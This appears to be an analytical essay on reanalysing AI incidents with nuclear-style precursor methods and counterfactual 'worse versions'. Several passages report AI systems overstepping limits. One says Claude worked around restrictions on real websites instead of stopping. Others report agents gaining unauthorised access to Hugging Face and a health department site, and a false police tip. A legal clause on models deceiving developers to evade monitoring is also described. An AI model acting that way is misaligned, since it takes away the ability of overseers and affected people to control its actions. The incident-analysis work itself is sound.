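A basic event is a failure that the model does not break down further. The small models are meant to be accurate only to within an order of magnitude, which is enough to tell a one-in-a-million event from a one-in-a-thousand event. Using the same model for every plant also makes the results easier to compare.

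Ayoub and colleagues found that the small model's results agreed well with published results from detailed models. This suggests that most of the detail in an industrial model makes little difference to a rough answer, but it doesn't test whether either kind of model predicts accidents. Even the small model needs about 250 failure probabilities and a settled account of what keeps a reactor safe, and it covers only reactors running at power.

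### What the method depends on

The reports are compulsory. Sattison calls compliance "virtually absolute", because the NRC's resident inspectors at every plant would readily notice an unreported failure and the penalties are severe. But plants do not usually have to report the failure of one line of equipment when another could do the same job, so the reports miss many failures. In 2023, four of the five precursors involved faults that the NRC knew of through its inspections and for which no plant had filed an event report.

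The analyst also needs to know in advance which systems matter and how they fit together. The screening criteria list those systems, and the event trees show what happens if each fails. Events that do not fit the trees are hard to score. In 1990 the programme identified 28 precursors, plus another 53 events that might have been significant but were impractical to analyse or had too little information available. By 1997 no events fell into that second group. But most of the NRC's plant models still leave out fires or floods that start inside the plant, although a fire has the highest score on its list. When faulty equipment might matter in a fire, analysts often have to use other studies to judge the added risk.

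Finally, every branch of the tree needs a probability. Idaho National Laboratory estimates how often diesel generators fail from industry records covering 1998 to 2022, and the NRC's models include the share of time that a diesel spends in maintenance, about 1.5%. Other estimates are based on less data. In the ETH model for pressurised water reactors, the largest pipe breaks occur 5.9 times per million reactor-years, or about once in 170,000 reactor-years. All the world's reactors together have run for far less time than that. For some human errors, the ETH team relied on how often the errors appeared in its own database of events and on expert opinion.

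The programme does not evaluate security-related reports. Test records can show how often a pump fails by accident, but they are little help in estimating how often someone trying to disable it would succeed.

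## What AI incident records contain and leave out

Nuclear analysts start from a compulsory report and a model of the plant. Anyone who wants to reanalyse an AI incident usually has to start from a news story. To estimate how likely a worse ending was, and how often such events happen, they need to know:

1. the initiating event;
2. which barriers failed, which held and which never came into play;
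3. what the AI system had access to and what it had permission to do;
4. how long it took someone to notice;
5. which people and property were at risk;
6. the exposure, for example in agent-hours.

An analyst can build an event tree from the initiating event and the barriers, and use access, detection time and the people at risk to estimate how much larger the loss could have been.

### A professor's lecture notes

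The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs the *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a database of AI-related news. According to an entry dated November 9, 2026, Anthropic's AI model Claude deleted a year's worth of lecture notes and a syllabus during a routine editing task. The files belonged to William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, who later got them back.

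| Fact needed | What the entry contains |
|---|---|
| Initiating event | Claude deleted files it was supposed to edit |
| Barriers | The files were recoverable, but the entry does not explain how |
| Access and permissions | A general remark about the risks of broad file access |
| Time to detection | Nothing |
| People and property at risk | One professor's notes and syllabus |
| Exposure | Nothing |

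The most important missing detail is how the notes were recovered. Permanent loss was very unlikely if Baude's computer made a backup every night. It was much more likely, and the event a closer call, if the notes survived only because Baude happened to have emailed them to a colleague. The monitor's software also tagged the case as having a "human-in-the-loop", but the entry does not show whether Claude asked before deleting anything. It is therefore unclear whether Baude approved the deletion, which would mean a barrier failed, or whether there was no such barrier.

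The news stories behind the entry may contain some of these answers, but probably not the exposure, because only Anthropic could know how often Claude edits people's files.

### Two public databases

The AI Incident Database is a nonprofit project launched in November 2020. Volunteers send in reports, mostly news articles, and human editors decide which ones describe an incident. The database covers any "alleged harm or near harm event" involving an AI system, so near misses belong in it. One entry from summer 2026 is about a Zoox robotaxi that crossed into the opposing lane and stopped near oncoming traffic.

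*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the database held 1,460 incidents and that 123 named contributors had sent in 84% of all submissions. The collection therefore depends heavily on what a small group of people happens to read. By the end of July 2026, the numbering had reached 1618, according to *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026).

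The OECD's monitor is larger and almost fully automatic. It takes clusters of news articles from a commercial service, and language models sort them into incidents, hazards and unrelated events. An incident must have led to harm, while a hazard could plausibly lead to an incident. Mengesha and colleagues counted 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards, and by November 10, 2026 the total had grown to about 18,935.

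Most of the recent entries that the monitor labels as hazards are not near misses. They include a forecast that Germany will lose 800,000 jobs to AI, Norway's limits on new data centres, and Microsoft's lobbying against a ban on Chinese components. The deletion of Baude's lecture notes was a near miss, but the monitor's software labelled it an incident because it treated the deletion itself as the harm. The software can also contradict itself. In one entry from November, the summary describes AI-assisted attacks in Hyderabad as "resulting in significant financial fraud", but the explanation of the label calls the case a hazard because no harm has occurred.

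Counting entries can also overstate the number of incidents. The monitor groups articles that appear within four days of each other, so a story covered again a week later can become a second entry. Mengesha and colleagues searched the monitor for American cases in which a chatbot had encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it, and found eight matching entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After they removed duplicates and general articles about the problem, one case remained for 2024 and three for 2025.

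### How the recorded harms came about

In *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (2025), Mia Hoffmann of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, used the AI Incident Database to study how AI causes harm. Hoffmann started with more than 200 incidents that CSET had already classified, traced the chain of events in each, and grouped the causes into six mechanisms. Because CSET had not chosen those incidents at random, Hoffmann then checked the categories on a random sample of 200.

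| Intentional harm | Unintentional harm |
|---|---|
| Developers design a system to do harm | The AI system makes an error or is biased |
| Users misuse a system | People fail to oversee the system properly |
| Attackers compromise a system | The system does harm because of the setting in which someone uses it |

This helps analysts choose barriers. If a human reviewer missed an AI system's mistake, an analyst can try to find out how often reviewers catch such mistakes. If a criminal misused a chatbot, the analyst also needs to know how often criminals try, a difficulty Woo also faced with terrorist plots. But reports often contain too little detail to identify the mechanism. Hoffmann notes that outsiders generally can't tell whether someone misused an existing model or built one for the purpose. He treats borderline cases as unintentional unless there is evidence to the contrary.

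Hoffmann also concludes that the risk of harm has so far depended only weakly on how capable a model is, since many incidents involve simple, single-purpose systems. This fairly describes the harms journalists have reported, but it is weak evidence about disasters larger than any on record. Hoffmann warns that the mix of incidents in the database may not match the mix in the world.

### A check against compulsory reports

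California gives researchers a rare chance to check how well the AI Incident Database covers self-driving cars, because companies that test them on its public roads must report collisions within ten days and mileage every year. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared these reports with the database's self-driving incidents from January 2019 to February 2025. The database had at most four incidents in any month, while the state registered up to 22 collisions. The correlation between the two monthly series was only 0.12. Allowing for late news coverage raised it to at most 0.20, which was still not statistically significant.

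The researchers then sorted every month into one of six phases, such as "rare occurrence" or "rapid expansion", using each source separately. The two sources gave the same phase in 15.3% of months, and chance alone would have produced 9.7%. *Cohen's kappa* expresses this as a share of the agreement that chance leaves over. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance:

κ = (0.153 − 0.097) / (1 − 0.097) = 0.062

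Some of the disagreement comes from the set-up. The paper counts 85 months, although its dates cover only 74. The database had no incidents in 46 of those 85 months, which put them in a phase that never occurred in the Californian data. The phases matched in about 13 of the remaining 39 months, compared with about eight expected by chance. The database also includes crashes outside California and crashes of Teslas under human supervision, so the two sources would differ somewhat even if journalists reported every collision. But car collisions are among the easiest AI failures to notice, so the database probably covers near misses less well.

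Abraham and colleagues think experts can learn more by reading the database's reports than by applying a formula to them. From their own reading, they identified the arrival of the robotaxi company Cruise in 2022 and its departure in 2023 as turning points, and both correspond to shifts in the Californian data. But they already knew what had happened to Cruise, so this is a weak test of their view.

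### More incidents or more use

The number of recorded incidents can rise because AI systems are getting more dangerous, because people are using them more, or because journalists are paying more attention. Mengesha and colleagues tried to separate the first two causes for the chatbot conversations about self-harm. Matching entries in the AI Incident Database rose sixfold, from two for 2024 to 12 for 2025. The researchers then estimated exposure from OpenAI's statement that about 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent.

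| American conversations about self-harm | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 4 million | 12 million |
| Chatbot responded badly | 2.4 million | 4 million |
| Share with a bad response | 60% | 33% |

On these estimates, the number of bad responses rose by about two-thirds, but the share of conversations that went wrong fell by nearly half. The figures are rough because the researchers applied OpenAI's numbers to every company's chatbots. OpenAI had also measured the share of bad responses on "challenging" conversations, so the share in ordinary ones may be much lower. After allowing for uncertainty, the researchers estimated only a 59% probability that use had grown while harm per conversation had fallen. Still, nobody could have inferred a possible fall from the incident count alone, or estimated exposure without OpenAI's figures.

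### How events drop out of the record

Mengesha and colleagues describe six filters that an event must pass before it appears in a public database. Someone has to detect the harm, recognise that AI was involved, record the event and disclose it. The database then has to pick up the report, and the event has to fit the database's definition of an incident. Dramatic harm to an English-speaking consumer in a wealthy country gets through easily, but when a credit-scoring model elsewhere penalises certain postcodes, the harm may never be detected.

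Small differences at each filter multiply into large ones. Suppose one kind of event has an 80% chance of passing each of the six filters and another has a 40% chance. The first kind gets into the database 26% of the time (0.8⁶) and the second 0.4% of the time (0.4⁶). If the two kinds are equally common, the database will contain 64 times as many of the first.

Near misses are especially likely to go unrecorded because there is often nothing to detect. In medicine, where hospitals look for them, they greatly outnumber accidents. Wei and Heim (2026), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, cite a hospital study in which 82% of reported safety incidents did no harm and fewer than 1% did major harm. They also cite an estimate that near misses happen up to 300 times as often as harmful events.

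Suppose, for example, that AI agents have 1,000 dangerous failures, of which 20 cause serious harm, and that journalists report 90% of those 20 and 2% of the rest. The record will then contain 18 seriously harmful failures and about 20 others. An analyst who relies on this record will conclude that nearly half of dangerous failures cause serious harm, although the true share is 2%. If the analyst instead works out the correct 2% from an event tree and multiplies it by the 38 recorded failures, the estimate will be 0.76 serious accidents, when there were 20. Statisticians can partly correct for missing reports, but only if they have some idea of how many are missing.

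Editors' choices also affect which incidents are recorded. Of the 148 entries that the AI Incident Database added from May to July 2026, at least 15 are about Kosovo, a country of fewer than two million people. Atherton, who edits the database, had noticed some reports of AI-generated videos around an election there and searched for older cases. Atherton warns readers not to treat such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs. Other small countries presumably have cases that nobody has searched for.

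### Which legal duties cover near misses

Reporting laws could fill some of these gaps, but as of late 2026 the main laws mostly apply after someone has been hurt. The table is based on the comparison in Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*.

| Law | Events that companies must report | Near misses |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of duties that protect fundamental rights; serious harm to property or the environment | Not covered |
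| California's SB 53 | Theft of or tampering with a frontier model's weights, or loss of control of it, that leads to death or injury; harm from a catastrophic risk; certain kinds of deception by a model | Only the deception clause |
| New York's RAISE Act | Same definition as California | Only the deception clause |

California's deception clause covers a frontier model (one of the most capable available) that deceives its own developer to get round controls or monitoring. The deception must show a materially higher risk of catastrophe, and deception during a test designed to provoke it does not count. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) identifies this as the only trigger in either the EU or the Californian law that clearly works before any harm has happened, with a partial exception for the EU's fundamental rights category. The paper also quotes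 California's clause on model weights, the numbers that make a model work, as including property damage, but the text in Sidhu and colleagues does not include it.

Incident reporting rules can leave out the kind of event that a reanalysis needs. Suppose an AI agent wipes a hospital's appointment system and the staff restore it within an hour. The event would probably not be reportable in the EU, because the disruption was reversible. It would not be reportable in California either, because nobody was killed or injured and the agent made a mistake without deceiving anyone.

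The laws' start dates narrow the coverage further. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) explains that the EU's reporting duty for high-risk systems began to apply on August 2, 2026, but lawmakers have postponed the other requirements for those systems to December 2027 and August 2028. New York's law takes effect in January 2027. None of the three laws requires the authorities to publish the reports, so outside analysts may never see them.

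The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30% had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. Australia may soon join that minority. In November 2026 its prime minister announced an AI regulator that will require rapid incident reports, after an OpenAI agent breached a health department website in June.

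### What developers hold

Much of what is missing from the public record probably exists inside AI companies. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, list what an investigator would want:

- logs of the agent's activity, including the user's instructions and the agent's written reasoning;
- documentation of the system and access to it;
- information about the tools the agent could use.

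An analyst could use these to fill in most of the table for Baude's lecture notes, but public databases rarely contain them because reporting is voluntary and the material is sensitive.

Pustozerova and colleagues would also record what an agent reads from and writes to its memory, because an attacker can plant instructions there long before they take effect. EU law requires companies to keep logs for at least six months but does not specify that the logs must cover memory or tool use. If someone discovers an attack more than six months after it began, the evidence of how it started may be gone.

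Companies don't notice everything either. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents.

In September 2026, Axios reported that leading AI companies were examining tens of thousands of episodes. Many may be false alarms, but if even one in ten was a real near miss, the companies would have records of more near misses than the AI Incident Database has entries in total.

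Anthropic published some of its own cases the next month in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies, and in most cases had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

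One of these cases comes with more of the facts an analyst needs than Baude's does. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website in July. The tip was marked as spam, so at least one barrier held. Anthropic took about two months to detect and report the problem, a delay the police called "unacceptable". An analyst could now ask how often such tips get past the spam filter and what the police do when one does. The number of similar tasks that Claude completed without incident is still missing.

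Companies also publish accounts of single events, as OpenAI did after its agents gained unauthorised access to systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. These accounts can be very informative, but the companies choose what goes into them. A company that monitors its agents closely and publishes what it finds will look more dangerous than one that does neither. Anthropic's review covers only the company's own evaluations and internal use, which may differ a great deal from what customers do with Claude.

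### Near-miss reporting and its drawbacks

Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted system for collecting near misses in AI. Wei and Heim suggest that governments and industry consider one, and they examine how other industries have done it. The usual model is American aviation. Pilots and other staff send reports to NASA, which does not regulate airlines. NASA removes the names, and the aviation regulator can't use the reports to punish anyone, with some exceptions. The system has received more than two million reports since 1975.

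The American rail regulator copied this aviation system and also had NASA run it, but only 23 of about 800 railway companies joined, and some of those later left because they thought it was ineffective. Wei and Heim suspect that an AI reporting system could also struggle to attract and keep members. AI companies compete fiercely and already share little about their models. The industry has almost no unions, whereas unions help run some of aviation's other reporting programmes. Because hospitals, banks and schools can all use the same AI model, knowledge of its failures is spread across far more organisations than in aviation.

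Fear of being sued also discourages people from reporting incidents. In a survey that Wei and Heim cite, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if the reports were protected from use in court. But such protection makes it harder to hold anyone responsible, and few reporting systems support both learning and accountability. A reporting system also has to define what counts as an incident. If the definition is too broad, product complaints may make the useful reports hard to find, and if it is vague, companies can argue that it doesn't cover their own failures.

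Gomez and colleagues propose that some events should trigger a report whether or not they do harm, just as countries must notify the World Health Organization of any case of smallpox. These events include theft of model weights, loss of control by the developer and help with making chemical or biological weapons. They also wrote a criterion for near misses and tested their whole framework on ten cases. The criterion covered an exposed database on a platform for AI agents, which had done little harm but could have done a lot. The framework excluded an alleged plot to use the poison ricin, although the researchers label it a near miss.

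Collecting detailed reports in one place creates security risks. Experts whom Pustozerova and colleagues consulted warned that sensitive data could leak and that attackers might target the reporting system itself.

Even two million voluntary reports don't show how often incidents happen, because the number of reports depends on how willing pilots are to write them. An analyst would also need to know what share of events people report, which can sometimes be estimated. In the longer 2025 version of their paper, Wei and Heim cite an estimate that 91% of collisions between commercial aircraft and wildlife reach the American regulator's systems, where at least ten other sources supplement the main one. To calculate a rate for AI agents, companies would have to publish how much their agents are used as well as the near misses, and they could do that now without a new reporting system.

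## Constructing worse versions of an AI incident and keeping them plausible

An analyst with a complete log of an AI incident would still have to decide which worse versions of it to consider. The most direct precedent is in *Transdisciplinary AI Observatory*, by Aliman, Kester and Yampolskiy (2020). They borrowed Woo's idea of downward counterfactuals and developed their own procedure for AI, which they called *retrospective counterfactual risk analysis*. They started from incidents and research demonstrations that they found by searching the web for articles from 2018 to 2020.

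### From incidents to eight clusters

The procedure has four steps:

1. Classify each incident by whether the danger came about on purpose or by mistake, and whether it arose before or after deployment.
2. Group similar incidents into clusters, such as AI-assisted fraud or biased algorithms.
3. Take the incidents one at a time and try, within a time limit, to think of a plausible worse version that reaches a chosen level of harm. Drop the incident if nobody can.
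4. Put the surviving incidents back into their clusters, and keep every cluster that still has at least one.

The researchers rated harm on a five-point scale: 1 for almost none, 2 for minor, 3 for major, 4 for lethal and 5 for a threat to humanity's existence. They set the threshold at 4, partly because people disagree less about deaths than about the severity of lesser harms. Eight of the fifteen clusters remained after this filter.

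| Danger arose | On purpose | By mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Before deployment | 5 of 7 clusters kept | 1 of 6 kept |
| After deployment | 1 of 1 kept | 1 of 1 kept |

Three of the eight involve fake or misleading material made with AI: harassment and blackmail, disinformation, and sexual voyeurism. Two cover research, one on malicious AI and the other on flaws in deployed systems. The other three are people's growing inability to tell real recordings from fakes, social pressure that builds up on AI-driven social media, and failures in conditions that designers had not foreseen.

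Some of the worse versions are close to what happened. Targets of fake pornography had already contemplated suicide, and in the worse version some of them die. Other versions are much further from the original incident. COVID-19 had disrupted AI systems trained on older data, and in the worse version the disease is more aggressive and doctors rely on medical AI that gives unreliable advice.

The high threshold removed cases that other analysts would want to keep. A fraudster obtained about $243,000 by cloning a chief executive's voice. The same trick could presumably cost a company $50 million, but the researchers found no lethal version and dropped the whole cluster. They also dropped the cluster containing errors in AI-assisted diagnosis, although a wrong diagnosis can kill. They don't explain why. A team with more time, or one that included a doctor, might have kept it.

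Aliman and colleagues attach no probability to any scenario, and they warn against treating the analysis as a prediction. They compare it to penetration testing, in which friendly hackers look for holes in an organisation's defences. The hackers may miss some holes, and criminals may never use the ones they find. Because the scenarios have no probabilities attached, later incidents can show whether the eight clusters were well chosen but can't test the accuracy of any odds.

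A bigger weakness is that the paper never defines "plausible". The real events in the two research clusters were mostly demonstrations by security researchers who wanted to expose flaws. In the worse versions, the researchers are malicious. The paper justifies this change on the grounds that the scenario is a downward counterfactual, but that reasoning would permit any change that makes things worse.

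### Six circumstances to change

Going through a list of circumstances makes the search for worse versions depend less on inspiration. Six circumstances apply to most incidents: the number of users, the system's permissions, the time to detection, the safeguards, the user's response and the setting. The table lists invented worse versions of the case of William Baude, the law professor whose lecture notes Claude deleted, each made by changing one of these circumstances.

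| Circumstance | What happened | Worse version | Evidence for its probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of users | One professor lost files | 500 people lose files on the same day | How often Claude makes this mistake, and why |
| Permissions | Claude could delete Baude's notes | Claude can also delete files on the law school's shared drive | Share of users who grant such access |
| Time to detection | Unknown, but soon enough to recover the files | Nobody notices until the end of term | How long similar deletions went unnoticed |
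| Safeguard | The files were recoverable | There is no backup | Share of users with a working backup |
| User's response | Baude got the files back | Baude asks Claude to repair the damage, and it overwrites the deleted files | What other users did after a deletion |
| Setting | University teaching | A clinic's patient notes | Share of similar tasks that involve medical records |

Changing one circumstance at a time shows which ones matter on their own. Late detection does no lasting damage if the backup keeps old files forever, but a missing backup can make the loss permanent even if Baude notices within seconds. *What's So Different About a Counterfactual?* (Lebow, 2000) describes epidemiologists working in much the same way. They might give a model of HIV a range of arbitrary values for the infection rate or the delay before symptoms, to find which combination of measures would do most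 to limit the spread. The values don't have to be probable for this purpose.

Analysts can't sensibly change the number of affected users until they know the cause. If Claude misread one oddly worded instruction, 500 deletions on the same day would require 500 separate misreadings. If a faulty update to the editing tool caused the deletion, everyone who used the tool that day was at risk, and it is surprising that only one professor lost files.

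Changing the setting is the most drastic of the six changes. A clinic has different staff, different software and legal duties to protect its records, so moving the incident there replaces it with a different one. It would be better to treat deletions in clinics as a separate type of event with its own exposure. Substituting a more capable model causes a similar problem because it changes the hazard.

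### Five tests of plausibility

Historians and political scientists have been arguing about what-ifs for much longer than AI researchers. In *Counterfactual Thought Experiments in World Politics*, Tetlock and Belkin (1996) proposed six criteria for a good what-if. It should state clearly what changes and what follows from it. The principles connecting the two should be consistent with each other and with the change. The what-if should also rewrite as few known facts as possible, fit established theories, fit established statistics, and have implications that can be checked against other cases. Lebow adopted four of these criteria, some in altered form, and added four more.

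An analyst of AI incidents can reduce these lists to five tests:

1. Change as little as possible.
2. Change only what was open at the time.
3. Keep everything else consistent with the change.
4. Follow known causal links.
5. State a probability.

The murder of Archduke Franz Ferdinand in 1914 shows how small a change can pass the first test. After one assassin had missed, the procession took a wrong turn and the archduke's car stopped right in front of Gavrilo Princip, who shot him. If the drivers had kept to the planned route, the archduke would probably have survived the day. Imagining the Cold War without nuclear weapons, by contrast, means changing a century of scientific history. Lebow calls that a "miracle" counterfactual and thinks it can still be useful for testing ideas, but it isn't a near miss. Lebow also warns against just counting changes, since several small, realistic ones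 can be more plausible than a single absurd one.

Whether a change was possible at the time depends on what else would have had to change. Some historians have argued that public health measures could have greatly reduced deaths from the Black Death. Fourteenth-century towns would first have had to believe that people could stop the disease, and then impose quarantines over their merchants' objections. Lebow considers both unrealistic for the period. In the Baude case, Claude could not have wiped the law school's shared drive unless someone had given it access, so the analyst has to include that decision in the scenario and ask how likely it was.

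The consistency test identifies scenarios in which the initial change could also have prevented a later event that the scenario depends on. One example is a scenario in which Richard Nixon wins the 1960 election and, being more hawkish than Kennedy, bombs the Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962. A more hawkish president might also have sent American forces to rescue the Bay of Pigs invasion in 1961. If Castro had fallen then, there would have been no communist Cuba to put missiles in.

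AI incidents have the same kind of connections. With 500 victims, someone is much more likely to complain within minutes, so an analyst who raises the number of users should also shorten the time to detection. A law school's shared drive is probably better backed up than a professor's laptop. Analysts who increase the potential harm without adjusting the safeguards will overstate the danger.

Following known causal links is harder for historians than for engineers. Niall Ferguson has argued that a more militaristic Germany might have averted the First World War. Lebow objects that Ferguson gives no grounds for thinking that a stronger Germany would have been more peaceful, and that its leaders might equally have become more willing to fight. He doubts that international relations has any generally accepted theories that could settle the question. An engineer can find out for certain whether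 a command moves files to a recycle bin or erases them, though nobody can be as sure what a panicking professor would do next.

The test can also be too strict. Virmajoki (2020), in *Squeezing Water out of Stones. On Historical Counterfactuals*, reviews Tetlock and Belkin's criteria and points out that rejecting every theory without adequate support would mean giving up counterfactual reasoning. Virmajoki prefers to map the different histories that rival theories allow. An analyst could do this for the professor's reaction by estimating the loss under two or three assumptions about what users do after a deletion.

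The analyst also has to follow the causal chain until the outcome settles. Lebow describes Colin Martin and Geoffrey Parker's argument about the Spanish Armada of 1588. They think that with better weather or different decisions, Spain might have landed an army and conquered England, but that England would soon have driven the Spanish out because the next king of Spain was a much weaker ruler. Similarly, a scenario about deleted files is incomplete if it stops at the deletion, because colleagues may have copies, students may have downloaded the notes, and a recovery company may be able to restore the disk.

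### A close world can be an improbable one

A small change can still be very unlikely, so the first test and the fifth can give different results. The philosopher David Lewis gave the best-known account of what makes a counterfactual true. Take the sentence "if there had been no backup, the notes would have been lost". On Lewis's account, we consider all the possible worlds with no backup and rank them by how similar they are to the actual one. The sentence is true if some world where the notes are lost is closer to ours than any where they survive. Roughly, a world is close if its history matches ours for as long as possible and then departs from it without a large breach of the laws of nature.

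This account doesn't depend on how often backups are missing, so the sentence about Baude's notes could be true even if only one professor in a million worked without a backup. Similarly, when a lottery ticket is one digit away from the jackpot, the world in which it wins is extremely close to ours, but the chance of winning was still tiny. Distant worlds can also be probable. Tuesday's traffic on a busy server differs from Monday's in thousands of details, yet an ordinary Tuesday is what you would expect.

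Virmajoki uses breakfast to illustrate a related confusion. Suppose you ate oatmeal this morning. If there had been no oatmeal in the kitchen and everything else had been the same, you would have eaten bread. But the most likely reason for having no oatmeal is that you hadn't been shopping, in which case there probably wouldn't have been any bread either.

Virmajoki wants to know what difference the oatmeal makes, and for that it is right to remove it and leave the rest of the kitchen alone. A risk analyst wants to know how often people go hungry, and so has to consider why the oatmeal might be missing. Let *w* stand for each way in which a safeguard could be absent. Then

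Pr(loss | no safeguard) = Σ Pr(*w* | no safeguard) × Pr(loss | *w*)

Suppose 10% of people who use Claude to edit files have no working backup. Of these, 80% chose not to have one because they keep copies elsewhere, and they would permanently lose their work only 5% of the time. The other 20% wrongly believe their backup is running, and they would permanently lose their work 90% of the time. The probability of permanent loss without a working backup is then 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 90% = 22%, and the overall probability is 10% × 22% = 2.2%.

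An analyst might take a professor who relied on a backup and imagine the same case without it, changing nothing else. The analyst would then use the 90% figure for everyone and get 9%, which is about four times too high. The estimate could also be too low, for instance if people without backups tend to be careless in other ways too.

Virmajoki objects that asking for the most likely circumstances leads to an infinite regress, because those circumstances have likely causes, which have likely causes of their own. In practice, an analyst can stop wherever there are data. A survey of how people back up their files would be enough here, and the analyst wouldn't need to know why they do it.

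### How plausible changes multiply

A story can be implausible even if each change in it is plausible. In Lebow's example, Mozart lives to 65 and develops a new style, other artists imitate it, Romanticism loses influence, nationalism stays milder, and there is no world war and no Holocaust. Lebow counts at least five steps. If each step has a 50% chance, the whole chain has a probability of about 3%, and with eight steps it drops to 0.4%.

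The same thing happens with an AI incident. The table shows a worse version of the Baude case in which the law school permanently loses its shared files. The percentages are invented, and none is below 20%.

| Change | Probability, given the changes above it | Probability of the story so far |
|---|---|---|
| Claude can delete files on the shared drive and does so | 30% | 30% |
| Nobody notices for a month | 20% | 6% |
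| The backup keeps deleted files for less than a month | 30% | 1.8% |
| Nobody has another copy | 20% | 0.36% |

The full story has about a 1 in 280 chance of happening. Someone who heard it told well might have guessed 1 in 5, because no single step is less likely than that.

The middle column has to give the probability of each change *given the ones before it*. A law school that lets an AI agent work freely on its shared drive may also be careless about checking its files and keeping backups. If so, the last three figures might be 40%, 60% and 50%, which would raise the probability of the story tenfold, to 3.6%. Shared causes also raised the nuclear estimates in this way.

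A low probability for one story also doesn't mean that the disaster is improbable. Lebow asks people to specify whether they mean one particular world, any world of a certain kind, or any world that differs from the real one. The law school could lose its files in many ways. If there were 20 independent routes, each with a 0.36% chance, the probability of disaster by at least one of them would be about 7%. An analyst could calculate that figure from an event tree covering all 20 routes, but would estimate only 0.36% by writing up just the most gripping one.

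### What people change and what they believe

People are selective about which details they change when they imagine an event going differently. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky told participants about a Mr Jones who had died in a collision on the way home from work. In one version he had taken an unusual route, and in another he had left at an unusual time. When asked how things might have gone differently, participants tended to change whatever had been unusual in the version they read. Hardly anyone mentioned that Mr Jones would have survived if he had reached the junction a few seconds earlier or later, though that change was tiny and about as likely as what happened.

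These participants were imagining better outcomes, so the finding may not fully apply to worse ones. But it suggests that analysts will be drawn to the strangest part of an incident, such as an AI agent ignoring an instruction, and may not think to change the age of the backup. Experts have a related habit. Lebow quotes the political scientist Steven Weber's complaint that a strict rule in favour of small changes encourages "varying only the familiar variables". Following a written list partly remedies both problems if the list includes some mundane details.

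Adding detail to a story makes it less probable but easier to believe. In 1982, Tversky and Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations the following year. They asked another group about a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by such a suspension. The second scenario can't be more probable than the first, because whenever it happens, the first happens too. Yet the second group's typical estimate was more than three times as high.

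Lebow reports similar effects. Lee Ross and colleagues showed people possible life histories for patients who had finished therapy. Those people then rated the events in the histories as more likely than a control group did, even when the researchers had told everyone the histories were entirely hypothetical.

Tetlock and Lebow tested foreign policy experts on the Cuban missile crisis. One group judged how inevitable the peaceful outcome had been. Another first read about three points at which the crisis could have gone differently, and a third also read arguments for why each of these was plausible. The more the experts had read, the less inevitable they thought the outcome. Lebow welcomes this as a cure for hindsight, which makes past events look more certain than they were. He may be right, but the experiment can't show which group was closest to the truth. People who spend a day in a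 workshop on worse versions of an AI incident will probably come away more worried, whether or not the incident justifies it.

These findings raise a problem for *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025), which recommends that analysts of AI catastrophes write "thick" narratives, full of causal detail. In its mathematical model, more detail makes the estimates of loss more precise. The model assumes that the errors in those estimates average out to zero, but the experiments on detail suggest that most errors about probability are overestimates.

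One solution is to use a detailed scenario to estimate the loss and a broader category of events to estimate the probability. Carpenter and colleagues take inspiration from a US government exercise in which insurers estimate what an imaginary terrorist attack would cost them. In the scenario, a car bomb with 100 pounds of TNT scatters radioactive caesium from a particular street corner in Atlanta at 11 a.m. on a Tuesday. The insurers need the street corner and the wind direction to work out which of their customers would be affected. They don't have to estimate how likely the attack is, but if they did, the street corner wouldn't help, and they would do better to consider all radioactive car bombs in American cities.

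### Can any incident become a catastrophe?

Sceptics can object that any incident ends in catastrophe if enough details are changed, so the exercise reveals nothing about the incident. *Downward Counterfactual Search for Extreme Events* provides an example, getting from a plane crash in the Atlantic to the September 11 attacks in three changes. A longer series of changes could probably turn the incident with Baude's lecture notes into a national emergency.

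Woo has a partial reply. According to one of Osama bin Laden's aides, bin Laden had the same thought when he heard of the crash in 1999, so the scenario was conceivable at the time and not only in hindsight. A scenario may matter because a person looking for ideas could adopt it, but this reasoning doesn't apply to accidents.

A minimum probability for the altered story is harder to evade than a limit on the number of changes. A limit of, say, two changes would rule out the most far-fetched stories, but an analyst can get around it by describing several changes as one. Moving Claude from a law school to a clinic, for example, could count as one change or a dozen. With a minimum probability, the analyst adds changes only until the probability of the story falls below a set level. That level should depend on how many incidents there are. With 10,000 similar incidents a year, a one in 10,000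 chance of catastrophe in each would mean about one catastrophe every year.

It also helps to fix the rules before anyone looks at the incidents. The analyst writes down which circumstances may change and by how much, what level of harm counts, and how long the search may last, then applies the same rules to every incident in the sample, including the unremarkable ones. If nearly every incident turns into a catastrophe, the rules are too loose to separate dangerous events from harmless ones. Aliman and colleagues' trial is mildly encouraging because they discarded many of their cases after finding no plausible lethal version, even with a loose standard of plausibility. Their time limit may have contributed to that, though, so the search is worth repeating with a longer one.

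The last safeguard is to have one group write the scenarios and another rate them. Aliman and colleagues also used two groups, but both wrote scenarios. The first chose the clusters and wrote its own worse versions. The second wrote scenarios for each cluster without seeing the first group's, then added any it had missed. This produced a wider variety of scenarios, but neither group had the job of challenging them.

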